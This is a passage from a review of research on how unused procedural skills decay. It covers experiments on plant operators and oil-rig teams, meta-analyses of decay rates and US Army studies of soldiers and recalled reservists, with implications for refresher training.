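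Students with and without a refresher also scored about the same on a knowledge test, 27 and 26 points out of 54. This is some evidence, though not strong, against giving operators a written test instead of having them start the plant, even though a written test would be cheaper. The evidence is limited because the students took the test after up to five start-ups, by which time those without a refresher had relearned a good deal.

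### Teams on an oil rig

Crews do most fallback work in plants, ships and control rooms, but few experiments have tested how teams lose a skill. In *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2024) trained 81 students in teams of three to respond to a simulated explosion at an offshore oil rig. Players direct rig workers, helicopters and boats to close valves and rescue survivors. In a team mission, each person directs one of these three groups, while in a solo mission one person directs them all. The students trained for five hours over two days and returned after 73 days on average.

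When they returned, some played a solo mission first and others a team mission. Solo scores fell by about 54 points, close to half, in either case. Team scores fell less when the members had each just played a solo mission. Those teams dropped from 234 points to 199, a loss of 15 percent, while teams that started with a team mission dropped from 207 to 114, a loss of 45 percent.

So ten minutes alone at the controls prevented most of the team's loss. Playing a team mission first did not improve solo scores, so the benefit probably didn't come from just playing an extra mission. The solo mission more likely helped because everyone rehearsed the whole job, whereas in a team mission each person practiced only a third of it. Crews might therefore do better in a joint drill if each member ran the full task alone first. But Arthur and colleagues did not set out to test this, and only 10 teams played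 in the team-first order, so someone should repeat the experiment before crews rely on the result.

The students also had a job aid on a second monitor throughout, including at the retest, but they still lost nearly half their solo score. Having the instructions in view is evidently not enough to prevent this loss when students must direct nine vehicles and workers while fires spread.

The experiment measured how well people did their tasks, but the ability to coordinate with others may fade separately. Arthur and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which three-person drone crews lost some of this ability after ten weeks or less, but soon recovered it.

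### How scoring changes the result

Ackerman and Tatel designed an experiment to show how much these results depend on measurement. In *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature*, they trained 150 people on four tasks and retested them after a month. Two tasks simulated air traffic control, one more realistically than the other, and two were versions of a search task that drew on perception and memory. Measurement bias was a particular problem when people relearned during the retest.

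The plant experiment by Kluge and colleagues shows how large the relearning bias can be. The 40 students without a refresher averaged 333 liters in their last two training runs. Two weeks later, they produced 138 liters on their first run, 58 percent less. On the last two of their five retest runs, they averaged 291 liters, 13 percent less than in training. Each run lasted at most three minutes, so most of the apparent decay disappeared within a quarter of an hour.

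The measured benefit of the refresher also depends on which run is scored. On the first run, students who had practiced in the second week produced almost twice as much as those who had not (267 liters against 138). From the third run on, the groups no longer differed significantly.

The choice of baseline can also exaggerate decay. Frank and Kluge compared each student's best of four training runs with the first run at the retest. A student's best run is partly luck, so output would probably have dropped somewhat even if nobody had forgotten anything.

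A fair test of a complex skill has to be long, which gives people more chance to relearn the skill during the test. An oil rig mission, for example, takes ten minutes, which is enough time to remember a lot. Arthur and colleagues suggest that this relearning is one reason complex skills can look more durable than simple ones. In an earlier experiment by the same group, individuals and teams lost only about 0.1 standard deviations on a complex command task after eight weeks.

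Researchers can also find large decay, moderate decay or none in the same performance, depending on whether they report speed, accuracy or a combination of the two. Suppose a trainee air traffic controller clears 30 planes an hour with 3 errors at the end of training, and 24 planes an hour with 1 error a month later. The trainee has become 20 percent slower but more accurate, with the error rate falling from 10 percent to 4 percent. The number of planes cleared correctly per hour has dropped from 27 to 23, a loss of 15 percent.

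A time limit can hide the difference between slowness and forgetting. In the plant experiment where steps depended on a reading, students without a refresher took 144 seconds on average in training and 231 seconds at the retest, when the limit was 240. Many of them must have run out of time. Some may have forgotten what to do and others may have needed only another minute, but both groups would have produced little or no gas. The difference matters to a planner because slow operators are still a usable fallback if the real plant can wait another minute.

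People can also keep their score up by working harder. At their first retest, the Delft participants moved the stick more than at the end of training and still tracked less accurately. Tracking error alone therefore does not measure the whole change, although Wijlens and colleagues think participants moved the stick more partly because they were motivated after a long break.

### Beginners and experts

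Nearly everyone in these experiments was a beginner. The Delft participants had practiced tracking for two and a half hours, the plant operators had trained for two hours, and the oil rig teams had trained for five. Wijlens and colleagues chose beginners because they could not reasonably ask working pilots to stop flying for six months.

Experiments disagree on whether more training reduces skill loss. In a 1968 simulation of space missions that Gawron describes, people with 60 training trials lost twice as much as people with 120. But Ammons and colleagues trained 465 students on a tracking task for either one hour or eight, and after two years the two groups performed equally well. Eight hours is too little to make anyone an expert, so this result doesn't show how years of practice would affect skill loss. Frank and Kluge expect job experience to reduce it only a little, because what matters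 is time spent on the particular task.

In 1967 Cotterman and Wood had twelve test pilots practice a simulated lunar landing and tested them again after gaps of 4 to 13 weeks. The longer the gap, the less likely they were to land successfully. Though expert pilots, they were beginners at lunar landing, and many people with fallback duties are likewise experienced in their jobs but beginners at the fallback task. An operator may have worked at a plant for twenty years and restarted it by hand only twice. Results from students may be a reasonable guide to how well that operator retains the restart procedure.

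Researchers are starting to test in real workplaces whether refresher training helps people retain unused skills. *What should I do now* describes short refreshers in the chemical industry, which has no common standard for such training. In one study, 24 trainee technicians practiced emergency skills in virtual reality, and in another, 45 people practiced teamwork skills on the job. Both refreshers showed some potential to counteract skill decay.

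Experiments on students are a much poorer guide to skills that people used every day for years before a machine took over, such as flying an approach by hand or reading X-rays. Nobody can build up that much practice in a laboratory, so the evidence has to come from people who already have the experience, such as working airline pilots.

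## Meta-analyses of how fast skills decay

A single experiment covers one task, one kind of trainee and a few retention intervals. A meta-analysis pools many studies, usually by expressing each loss in standard deviations. In all three large meta-analyses of skill decay, people lost more skill over longer intervals, but the estimates of the loss differ a good deal.

### The first two estimates

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues published the best known of the three in 1998. According to Tatel, they pooled 189 data points from 53 articles and found almost no loss within a day of training but a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. A loss that large would take an average trainee down to about what was the 8th percentile when training ended.

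The figure for a year is weak because only about 2 percent of the data points had intervals that long, and half had intervals of a week or less. The losses also didn't rise steadily with time. People had lost 1.52 standard deviations in the second week but only 0.65 after one to three months. Skills don't return without practice, so the studies with short intervals presumably used tasks that people forget faster. Comparing different intervals therefore mixes the effect of time with the effect of the task, a problem that also affects the later meta-analyses.

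*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (Wang, 2010) pooled 111 effects from 35 manuscripts. Wang and colleagues published a version as a book chapter in 2013. The meta-analysis included only training relevant to workplaces, and it shares only eight articles with the 1998 meta-analysis. The average loss was 0.38 standard deviations, compared with 0.95 in the 1998 one. The loss was 0.08 within a day of training and between 0.24 and 0.84 at longer intervals, with no clear linear trend. No interval exceeded 180 days, so these data don't show whether a yearly refresher is enough.

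### A loss rate per month

Both of these meta-analyses sorted studies into bins of unequal width, such as 29 to 90 days, which makes it hard to work out a monthly rate. Tatel and his supervisor, Phillip Ackerman, treated time as a continuous variable instead. For Tatel's dissertation, a team screened 20,379 sources and kept 457, covering tasks such as intubation, starting a tank engine and throwing darts. The published version, *Procedural skill retention and decay*, uses 1,344 effect sizes. The dissertation uses 1,352, gives nearly the same results and includes the detailed tables.

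The method is called meta-regression. Imagine a chart with months without practice along the bottom and skill lost up the side, where each result is one dot. The regression finds the straight line that best fits the dots, with more weight on the more precise results. Tatel fitted separate lines for accuracy, speed and mixed scores that combine the two. If $L$ is the loss in standard deviations and $m$ is the number of months, the lines are:

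$$\text{accuracy: } L = 0.25 + 0.08m$$

$$\text{speed: } L = 0.14 + 0.06m$$

$$\text{mixed: } L = 0.58 + 0.06m$$

Tatel also pooled people's gains during training, which averaged 1.49 standard deviations for accuracy, 1.89 for speed and 2.47 for mixed scores. The table shows the predicted losses and the share of those gains that would remain.

| Months without practice | Accuracy: loss (gain left) | Speed: loss (gain left) | Mixed: loss (gain left) |
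|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48 (68%) | 0.33 (83%) | 0.77 (69%) |
| 6 | 0.72 (52%) | 0.52 (72%) | 0.96 (61%) |
| 12 | 1.18 (20%) | 0.90 (52%) | 1.33 (46%) |
| 24 | 2.12 (none) | 1.66 (12%) | 2.07 (16%) |

After six months, the average person is about as accurate as someone at the 24th percentile was at the end of training. After a year, the same person would be at about the 12th percentile.

The lines don't start at zero. The accuracy line shows a loss of a quarter of a standard deviation before any time has passed, which can't be forgetting. Some of it may be lost warm-up. Some may arise because people forget quickly in the first days and slowly later, as on a power curve. The best straight line through such results starts too low and then falls too gently.

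Tatel also tried fitting curves. They fit speed and mixed scores no better than a straight line did. They fit accuracy better, but implied that people regain skill during part of the time without practice, so he reported the straight line. The steady monthly loss is therefore weak evidence against the power curves that memory researchers favor, and against lengthening the gaps between refreshers. The loss also can't stay steady for long, because at 24 months the accuracy line predicts that people who gained 1.49 standard deviations from training would lose 2.12, leaving them worse than before they were trained.

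The half-loss time is how long people take to lose half of what they gained in training. *Procedural skill retention and decay* puts it at about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 for speed and 11 for mixed scores. For accuracy, half the gain is about 0.75 standard deviations. People lose 0.25 standard deviations in the initial drop and then 0.08 a month, so losing the other 0.5 takes a little over six months.

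These times are rough estimates. The 95 percent confidence interval for the monthly loss is 0.06 to 0.10 for accuracy and 0.02 to 0.11 for speed. With the other numbers held fixed, these intervals give a half-loss time of about 5 to 8 months for accuracy and about 7 months to more than three years for speed.

The gains and losses also come from different sets of results, 560 for the gain in accuracy and 829 for the loss. The 6.5 months therefore comes from a ratio of two averages, and researchers did not observe it in any one group. A larger gain in training makes the half-loss time longer, even if people lose the same amount afterward. For well over a year, people lose more on mixed scores than on accuracy, yet mixed scores have the longer half-loss time because people gained more on them in training. More than 80 percent of the mixed results come from medical and dental tasks, and Tatel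 suspects that beginners were worse at those to start with. For a fallback skill, the size of the drop matters more than the share of the original gain that remains.

### Which skills last longer

Tatel also tested whether the rate of loss depends on the kind of task or the design of the study. Four factors looked important: whether the task was artificial or real, how complex it was, whether people practiced occasionally during the interval, and whether the instructions matched the scoring.

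The last of these probably has little to do with forgetting, since instructions can't make people forget faster. When researchers measured accuracy after telling people to be fast, or to be both fast and accurate, it fell by 0.16 standard deviations a month instead of 0.08. Tatel thinks people may have balanced speed and accuracy differently at the retest than at the end of training.

The table shows the accuracy results for the other three factors, calculated from the separate regressions in the dissertation's appendices. Two raters scored each task's complexity from 1 to 3. The rows for steps use the lowest and highest scores for the number of distinct steps.

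| | Initial drop | Loss per month | Loss at 1 month | Loss at 6 months | Loss at 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tasks | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 1.09 | 2.05 |
| Real-world tasks | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Few steps | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 1.39 |
| Many steps | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| No reported practice | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 1.17 |
| Occasional practice | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 1.04 |

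The overall rate of 0.08 a month combines a fast rate for laboratory tasks, such as keeping a pointer on a rotating disc, with a much slower one for real-world tasks, such as resuscitation, driving or shooting. An employer should probably ignore the laboratory rate. But people retain more skill on real-world tasks only after about two months. Before that, they have lost slightly more than on laboratory tasks, because the initial drop is larger.

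In every pair of rows, the group that loses skill more slowly has the larger initial drop. The straight line may be partly responsible. Suppose people forget both kinds of task along the same curve, steep at first and then flat. If researchers mostly retest laboratory tasks within days and real tasks after months, the laboratory line will follow the steep part of the curve and the real-world line the flat part. Skills would then appear to decay at different rates on the two kinds of task even though they don't. Tatel offers another explanation, that people are more motivated to do well on tasks they might really use.

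On real-world medical and dental tasks, people drop by 0.53 standard deviations at the start and then lose about 0.04 a month. On military and transport tasks, they drop by 0.22 at the start and then, on average, lose nothing more. In sports, they improve slightly. These results don't establish that soldiers and drivers don't forget, because there were only 66 military and transport results for accuracy, and a loss of 0.08 a month is well within the uncertainty around the slope. Tatel did not find enough evidence to say that the kinds of real-world task differ from one another.

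People lost skill more slowly on complex tasks than on simple ones, and Wang found much the same. One possible reason is that complex tasks take more attention to learn. But real-world tasks were also more complex than laboratory ones, so the effects of complexity and realism may be the same effect.

Skill at complex tasks decays at a slower rate, but it can still be worse when an emergency comes because the initial drop is larger. On mixed scores, people drop by 0.89 standard deviations at the start on tasks with many steps and by 0.09 on tasks with few. It takes about seven months for the total loss on tasks with many steps to become the smaller of the two. *Surgery and technical skill decay*, a review of how surgeons lose technical skills, reports similar results. In one of its studies, medical students had lost moderately difficult and difficult keyhole-surgery skills, such as knot tying,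 after 11 weeks. In another, only some skills had declined after six months, presumably the most complex ones, such as cutting and applying clips. Someone planning drills for the first half-year shouldn't assume that people will remember a complicated procedure better than a simple one.

The results on occasional practice need even more care. Tatel counted practice as occasional if people had some access to the task, for example a simulator that medical students could use if they wanted to, or if they had already taken an earlier retest. These people lost accuracy at a quarter of the usual rate. Yet they had lost more than the others at every interval up to about ten months, because the line fitted to their results starts so low. Practice surely didn't cause that larger early loss. These 83 results, out of 829, probably came from studies with harder tasks or a different kind of trainee, and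 those differences could also explain the slower decay. Testing whether practice slows decay requires trials in which researchers decide who gets the practice.

Occasional practice made no clear difference for speed. Tatel could think of no theoretical reason for this and suspected that there were too few studies, or that researchers had failed to report some of the practice.

The meta-analyses also disagree about whether people lose skill faster on continuous or discrete tasks. In the laboratory, people retained flight control for months but forgot cockpit procedures. Wang's results fit that pattern, with a loss of 0.30 on continuous tasks and 0.44 on discrete ones. Arthur and his colleagues found the opposite in 1998, with a loss of 1.04 on continuous tasks and 0.71 on discrete ones. They attributed this to their sample, in which most of the continuous tasks were also mental ones. Tatel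 found that people lost accuracy equally fast on both kinds of task, but on mixed scores they lost skill faster on discrete tasks.

The bomb-toss experiment is more convincing on this point because the same people did both kinds of task, whereas a meta-analysis compares golfers in one study with nurses in another. Many jobs also involve both kinds of task. A surgeon follows a fixed order of steps and adjusts continuously within each one, so an operation is hard to classify.

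### Mental and physical skills

Tatel included only skills that involve bodily movement, so evidence on purely mental skills has to come from the two older meta-analyses, which included both kinds.

In the 1998 meta-analysis, people lost an average of 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. Wang found the most decay on tasks with moderate mental demands and almost no physical ones. Decay was least on strongly physical tasks with few mental demands, where people scored 0.23 standard deviations higher at the retest.

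Tatel applied the 1998 method to the motor-skill studies published up to that year to see what Arthur and his colleagues would have found if they had looked only at motor skills. The table compares their results with his results for accuracy, with the number of data points in parentheses.

| Time without practice | All skills, 1998 | Motor skills only |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 1.01 (89) | 0.13 (91) |
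| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 (13) | 0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 (19) | 0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 (33) | 0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 (7) | 0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 (11) | 1.12 (6) |
| More than a year | 1.27 (3) | 2.51 (7) |

(The 1998 column leaves out three results from the first day. It covers 178 data points rather than 189, which may be why the loss after a year is 1.27 here and not 1.4.)

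In the first week, people lost one standard deviation across all skills but very little on motor skills, which suggests that mental skills fade much sooner. After about a month, the gap has mostly gone. A likely reason for the early gap is that the 1998 studies included tasks such as memorizing nonsense syllables, which people forget quickly because the syllables connect to nothing else they know.

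So it isn't clear how well the finding applies to skilled mental work. A lawyer who reviews contracts has related knowledge to draw on, unlike someone memorizing nonsense syllables, and uses some of it every day even when software writes the first draft. On the other hand, Wang looked only at training with some relevance to work and still found more decay on mental tasks. It seems reasonable to expect mental fallback skills to fade at least as fast as motor skills, but none of the three meta-analyses gives a monthly rate for them.

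### How far one task can be from the average

Even for motor skills, time without practice explains little of the variation between studies. In the 2023 regressions, it accounts for about 14 percent of that variation for accuracy, 15 percent for mixed scores and 5 percent for speed. For accuracy, only about a sixth of the remaining variation comes from chance differences between samples, and the rest comes from real differences in the tasks, the people or the way researchers ran the studies.

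For accuracy, the spread of true results around the line has a standard deviation of 0.65. This makes it possible to estimate where a new task is likely to fall. At six months the average loss is 0.72, and 95 percent of tasks should lie within

$$0.72 \pm 1.96 \times 0.65,$$

which runs from a loss of about 2.0 standard deviations to a *gain* of about 0.6. At the bottom of that range, the average person would perform worse than almost everyone did at the end of training. At the top, people would have improved without practicing. About 13 percent of tasks should show no loss at all after half a year.

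The half-loss time varies just as much. About two-thirds of tasks fall within 0.65 of the average line. If the slope and the gain from training are the same, people take about 15 months to lose half their gain on a task 0.65 above the average line, compared with 6.5 months on the average line. On a task 0.65 below it, they have lost more than half their gain as soon as training ends.

Some of this spread is an artifact. People can't become more accurate by not practicing for six months, but 122 of Tatel's results show an improvement after more than a week away. He thinks it likely that people relearned the skill during the retest, traded speed for accuracy, or practiced without the researchers knowing. In studies that measured both speed and accuracy, the two losses correlated at only 0.16, so a study that reports just one of them may miss most of the decline. All three problems mostly make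 decay look smaller than it is, so the true average loss may well be larger than 0.08 a month.

Dropout could bias the estimates in the same direction. In one study, 13,176 people finished the training, but only 726 took the first retest and 258 the second. Tatel's method gives a study this large an appropriate weight, but it can't correct for who came back. If those who returned were more motivated or had used the skill in the meantime, the rest had probably forgotten more.

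Researchers may also prefer to publish results that show little decay, because many are evaluating a course and would like its effects to last. Tatel found that unpublished studies reported larger losses of accuracy overall, 0.53 against 0.35. But the loss grew faster with time in the published studies, so the bias has no clear direction, and he doubts that it changed the results much. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine*, a review of 37 studies, found that 30 had measured retention to evaluate a teaching method. Few had set out to measure decay itself, and most didn't explain how they chose when to retest people.

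Long intervals remain rare. Of the 493 intervals in Tatel's main data set, 44 percent were shorter than a week, and only 29 were longer than six months. He left out two of those, of five and ten years, because such extreme values would have skewed the fitted line. The data therefore give moderate support to the prediction for six months, but the one for two years is close to a guess. This is a limitation because most people who need a fallback skill will need it after months or years.

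He also had to exclude studies that reported only pass rates, since pass rates don't show how far scores fell. The pooled figures therefore can't show how many people would still pass.

Medical skills decay at widely different rates. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a systematic review, reports that skill in emergency airway management and defibrillation declines between four and six months after training, and skill in keyhole surgery after six to eight months. Skill in inserting catheters for dialysis doesn't decline until after a year. These dates are rough, since small studies detect a decline later than large ones. In one study in the review, trainee orthopedic surgeons who had learned keyhole shoulder surgery on a simulator had lost the skill completely after six months. In another, anesthetists kept 80 percent of the emergency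 airway skills they had learned on a simulator, which may be because they manage airways as part of their job. Most of the studies tested beginners or recent graduates, so the averages may overstate skill decay among experienced staff.

Beginners can also do much better than the average. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, people who had learned to stitch tiny tubes still had 76 percent of their gain in speed and 68 percent of their reduction in errors a year later. Tatel's lines predict 52 percent for speed and 20 percent for accuracy. The estimate for errors is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 25 to 92 percent. Most of the extra errors were dropped needles and threads. Unnecessary punctures of the tube, which would matter more to a patient, did not become more frequent.

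The averages are still useful for deciding when to test people for the first time. Suppose a plant has no record of how well its operators remember a manual start-up. By three months, accuracy has fallen on average by about half a standard deviation, enough to fail many people who only just passed, so three months is a sensible guess for the first test. The operators' own scores are then a better basis for the next interval than any pooled rate. The half-loss time of 6.5 months would be too long an interval, because an operator who finished training just above the pass mark will fail long before losing half of what the training taught.

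## Army studies of soldiers and recalled reservists

Armies rely on people who may have to use skills they have not practiced for years. In the United States, the extreme case is the Individual Ready Reserve, a pool of former soldiers who have finished active duty and belong to no unit but can be recalled in an emergency. Bodilly, Fernandez and colleagues (1986), in *Individual Ready Reserve Skill Retention and Refresher Training Options*, found that fewer than 5 percent of the enlisted members got any refresher training, although they spent an average of four to six years in the pool. The retention studies available at the time covered less than a year and had tested nobody from this group.

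Bodilly and colleagues proposed sorting skills by how fast they decay and how soon people will need them. The services could leave slowly decaying skills alone, periodically refresh the ones that soldiers need at once, and refresh the rest after the call-up if there is time. If a skill decays fast and is slow to refresh, planners might have to stop counting on the reservists who use it. The same sorting would work for fallback skills in a plant or a hospital, including the last option. Sorting skills this way requires knowing how fast each one decays, but no army can run a retention study on every task.

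### Predicting the loss from the task

The US Army tried to use a questionnaire to predict how well soldiers would retain a skill. *Acquisition and Retention of Soldiering Skills* (Rose, Czarnolewski and colleagues, 1985) describes the three-year project behind it. The project started from earlier Army experiments, which Hagman and Rose had reviewed in 1983. In those experiments, retention depended on four features of a task that a sergeant can judge without testing anyone: how difficult it was, how many steps it had, whether one step prompted the next, and whether the steps seemed related to the task.

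The questionnaire is called the User's Decision Aid. Someone who knows the task answers ten questions about it and adds up the points. A higher total means slower forgetting. The point values in the table come from the *User's Manual for Predicting Military Task Retention*, which Rose, Radtke and colleagues (1985) wrote for Army trainers.

The last two columns rate a civilian fallback task, restarting a pump by hand. In this example, the restart has more than ten steps, only some of them in a fixed order. Most steps show the operator whether they worked, and the time limit is generous. The operator has to make fairly subtle judgments, remember four to eight moderately difficult facts, and adjust a valve with some finesse. The final column adds an excellent job aid, meaning one that lets a person do the task correctly with no other information or help.

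| Question | Points for each answer | Pump, no aid | Pump, excellent aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a job aid? | yes 1, no 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2. How good is it? | excellent 56, very good 25, marginally good 2, poor 1 | skip | 56 |
| 3. How many steps are there? | one 25, two to five 14, six to ten 12, more 0 | 0 | skip |
| 4. Do the steps have a required order? | none do 10, all do 5, some do 0 | 0 | skip |
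| 5. Does the task itself show whether each step is right? | all steps 22, most 19, a few 11, none 0 | 19 | skip |
| 6. Is there a time limit? | no 40, an easy one 35, a hard one 0 | 35 | 35 |
| 7. How much thinking does it take? | almost none 37, simple 28, complex 3, very complex 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 8. How many facts must people memorize? | none 20, one to three 18, four to eight 13, more 0 | 13 | 20 |
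| 9. How hard are the facts to remember? | no facts 34, not hard 31, somewhat hard 12, very hard 0 | 12 | 34 |
| 10. How much fine motor skill does it take? | none 2, a little 0, considerable 16, very great 3 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | | 98 | 165 |

The manual has tables for turning the total into a prediction. They follow a simple rule. If $S$ is the total and $w$ is the number of weeks since the last practice, the percentage of people who can still do the task is

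$$P = 100 \times \left(\frac{S - 80}{100}\right)^{w/8}$$

The total minus 80 is therefore the percentage who should still pass after eight weeks. For the manual's example, a task with a score of 140, the rule gives 60 percent after eight weeks and 36 percent after sixteen.

| Weeks since last practice | Pump, no aid (98) | Manual's example (140) | Pump, excellent aid (165) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 88% | 96% |
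| 4 | 42% | 77% | 92% |
| 8 | 18% | 60% | 85% |
| 16 | 3% | 36% | 72% |
| 26 | under 1% | 19% | 59% |

This is an exponential curve. If forgetting follows a power curve instead, the lower rows are too pessimistic.

The prediction can also depend heavily on a single answer. If a second rater thinks the restart takes only simple thinking, the unaided score rises from 98 to 123, and the prediction for eight weeks rises from 18 to 43 percent. If the rater instead thinks the time limit is hard to meet, the score drops from 98 to 63. The rule no longer works below 80, and the prediction is effectively zero. Raters in an early trial agreed closely, but several of them were specialists in the tasks or in the method. A plant manager using the questionnaire should probably ask three or four operators to rate the task separately and check how much their scores differ.

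Rose and colleagues also ask raters to judge the task as soldiers would do it on a test rather than in the field, so for a pump that fails at night in a flooding basement, even the right answers may give too high a prediction.

### What a job aid changes

The job aid makes a large difference to the pump's score, but most of that difference rests on an assumption. None of the 54 tasks that Rose and colleagues used to set the points had an excellent job aid, and only five had any aid at all. They gave an excellent aid 57 points, the total for the best possible answers to the three questions it lets the rater skip (25, 10 and 22). Soldiers passed tasks with a good aid 61 percent of the time and tasks with a poor one 64 percent of the time, though with so few tasks the difference means little.

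Better evidence comes from the project's first year, when the researchers tested tracked-vehicle mechanics. The mechanics worked from technical manuals, as they do on the job. After two months they averaged fewer than one error per task, and those who had practiced more at the start did no better than the rest. But the mechanics took substantially longer on every task. Rose and colleagues suspected that the mechanics, who had no time limit, "took their time and did it right".

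Because the mechanics had time to stop and read the manual, forgetting seems only to have slowed them down. The students in the oil rig simulation probably did not have that time.

The next year, the team tested infantrymen who had no manuals to follow. After two months, none could correctly name a set of military vehicles, and very few could tell friendly vehicles from enemy ones. They retained their skill at most physical tasks well.

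### How accurate the predictions were

Rose and colleagues set the points using pass rates on infantry and basic-training tasks about two months after training. They then trained about 140 howitzer crew members on 22 tasks, such as assembling the breech or sighting a target, and retested groups of them at two-month intervals.

| | 2 months | 4 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted pass rate | 71% | 53% | 41% |
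| Average actual pass rate | 75% | 60% | 79% |
| Correlation across tasks | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

The correlations show that the questionnaire ranked the tasks in roughly the right order. Predictions for individual tasks were off by an average of about 9 percentage points at two months and 19 at four. For example, the predicted pass rate at four months for checking that a machine gun works was 61 percent, but 96 percent of the soldiers passed.

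Pass rates rose at six months, but the crews had trained with their unit in the meantime, and some had already taken one or two of the tests. These results therefore can't show whether the predictions are accurate at six months. A similar problem affected the six-month infantry results. This leaves the method without a reliable test beyond four months, although the manual's tables extend to twelve.

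Even the earlier correlations somewhat overstate how well the points predict retention. Rose and colleagues call the comparison a "true" test because they set the original points without the howitzer tasks. But they had tried several dozen formulas and kept the one that best fitted these same crews at two and four months. They also added the question about time limits after seeing crews fail by running out of time, then recalculated the points with the howitzer tasks included.

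Stothard and Nicholson (2001), in *Skill Acquisition and Retention in Training*, reviewed the method for the Australian Army and had two main complaints. Hardly anyone had validated it, and it ignores how well people learned the task in the first place. On this questionnaire, an operator who has restarted the pump once and one who has restarted it fifty times get the same prediction. They still called it the only usable predictive model available. (Their example, 45 percent after two weeks for a score of 120, looks like a misreading. The Army's rule gives 80 percent after two weeks and 45 percent after seven.)

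The howitzer crews' mistakes may be more useful to a planner than their scores. On most tasks, soldiers had trouble with only one or two steps, usually steps that seemed arbitrary or had no cue on the equipment. When aligning a telescope with the gun barrel, they forgot to subtract 2.3 units from the elevation to correct for an off-center hole. When reassembling a machine gun, they had to remember without a cue that a hinge pin goes on the right.

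Other soldiers remembered a procedure without understanding it. In one test of a leveling instrument, the soldier sets one scale to zero and the other to one, levels the instrument, and then swaps the settings to see if it is still level. Many soldiers set both scales to zero and then both to one, and reported that a working instrument was broken. A label might prevent the mistake with the hinge pin, but preventing this one probably requires explaining what the test is for.

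### Extra practice at the start or a refresher later

An experiment by Schendel and Hagman addresses the factor that the questionnaire leaves out. They trained 38 Army reservists to take apart and reassemble a machine gun, and scored them on 35 separate actions. All the reservists practiced until they had done it once without a mistake, which took about half an hour.

One group stopped training at that point. A second group immediately did the same number of trials again, which took another 15 to 20 minutes. The third group did the same number of extra trials four weeks later, as a refresher. After eight weeks, all three groups took a test.

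| Group | Errors at 4 weeks, before the refresher | Errors at 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| No extra practice | not tested | 6.2 |
| Extra practice at the start | not tested | 2.2 |
| Extra practice as a refresher at 4 weeks | 5.3 | 2.7 |

People who got extra practice at the start made 65 percent fewer errors than the group that got no extra practice, and people who got the refresher made 57 percent fewer. The extra-practice and refresher groups differed by only half an error, which was not statistically significant.

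The comparison isn't quite even, because the refresher group had last handled the gun four weeks before the final test, while the group with extra practice at the start had gone the full eight weeks without it. The extra-practice group still did just as well. This doesn't fit well with the spacing effect, which should have favored the refresher.

For a skill that must be ready on any day, the four-week column matters most. Just before their refresher, people in the third group were making more than five errors each. The second group made only 2.2 errors at eight weeks, so it had presumably retained the skill better throughout. Schendel and Hagman suggested that the Army could hold half as many refreshers, each twice as long, at least for tasks that are neither dangerous nor tiring.

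That conclusion rests on only one task and groups of ten and twelve people. Schendel and Hagman left two people out of the comparison because they had mistakenly been given too little extra practice. More than half of the reservists had trained on this gun before, so many were partly relearning it. The refresher was weak, since nobody demonstrated the procedure again and only five of the twelve got back to a perfect run. Results at eight weeks also don't show how the groups would compare after six months.

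Field results on extra practice are less encouraging. In the howitzer study, some soldiers practiced until they had done a task correctly three times instead of once. They passed at a higher rate than the others after two months, but the advantage had disappeared by four months. The others may have caught up by training with their unit, or the benefit of two extra correct runs may not last long.

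Schendel and Hagman also asked the reservists how many trials they would need to get back to a perfect run. Their guesses were about right for the group as a whole, but individual guesses were almost unrelated to the number of trials each person needed (correlation 0.08). Most people needed only one to three trials, which left little room for a strong correlation. Still, a planner shouldn't rely on operators to notice when they need a refresher.

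### Reservists after years away

In 1991 the Army recalled about 20,000 members of the Individual Ready Reserve for the Gulf War. It started with those who had left the Army within the past year because it assumed they would be the quickest to retrain. *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve* (Wisher, Kern and colleagues, 1994) summarizes tests of a sample of the recalled soldiers. As usual, the soldiers lost the most skill soon after leaving, and their scores on aptitude and job tests predicted how much they had lost.

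In 1993, researchers studied relearning during a mobilization exercise at Fort Leonard Wood. Volunteers who had trained as combat engineers, the soldiers who lay mines and build bridges, returned for a five-day course after seven months to more than ten years away. They spent three of the five days on 18 engineering tasks, such as tying knots, setting explosive charges and installing mines.

Wisher and colleagues analyzed results for 76 engineers. The average score on written questions about the engineering tasks rose from 62 percent before the course to 74 percent after it. The average on questions about material the course left out stayed at 48 percent, so the gain didn't come from simply taking a second test.

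How much the engineers knew by the end depended on their aptitude and on how long they had served. Wisher and colleagues counted a score of at least 70 percent as proficient. Of the engineers who had served a full tour of active duty, 75 percent were proficient, compared with 53 percent of those who had served on active duty only for initial training. The difference by aptitude was larger. Of those in the upper half on the armed forces' entrance test, 93 percent were proficient, compared with 47 percent of those in the lower half.

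In the hands-on tests, aptitude mattered only for people who had not served a full tour. Those in the upper half for aptitude did 90 percent of the tasks without an error or a prompt, and those in the lower half did 75 percent. For engineers who had served a full tour, years of doing the job had apparently made up for lower aptitude.

Time away made no systematic difference to what people knew on arrival, how much they gained, or how well they did the tasks afterward. The researchers compared people who had been out for up to two years, for two to four years, and for longer. The report isn't entirely consistent, because in a separate regression months since release was one of three strong influences on the written scores.

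This result may still be consistent with other research on decay, because everyone in the exercise had been away for at least seven months, and most of the early loss happens before then. On the flattest of the power curves described earlier, people lose only 3 more percentage points between six months and a year. A study of 76 people could easily miss a difference that small.

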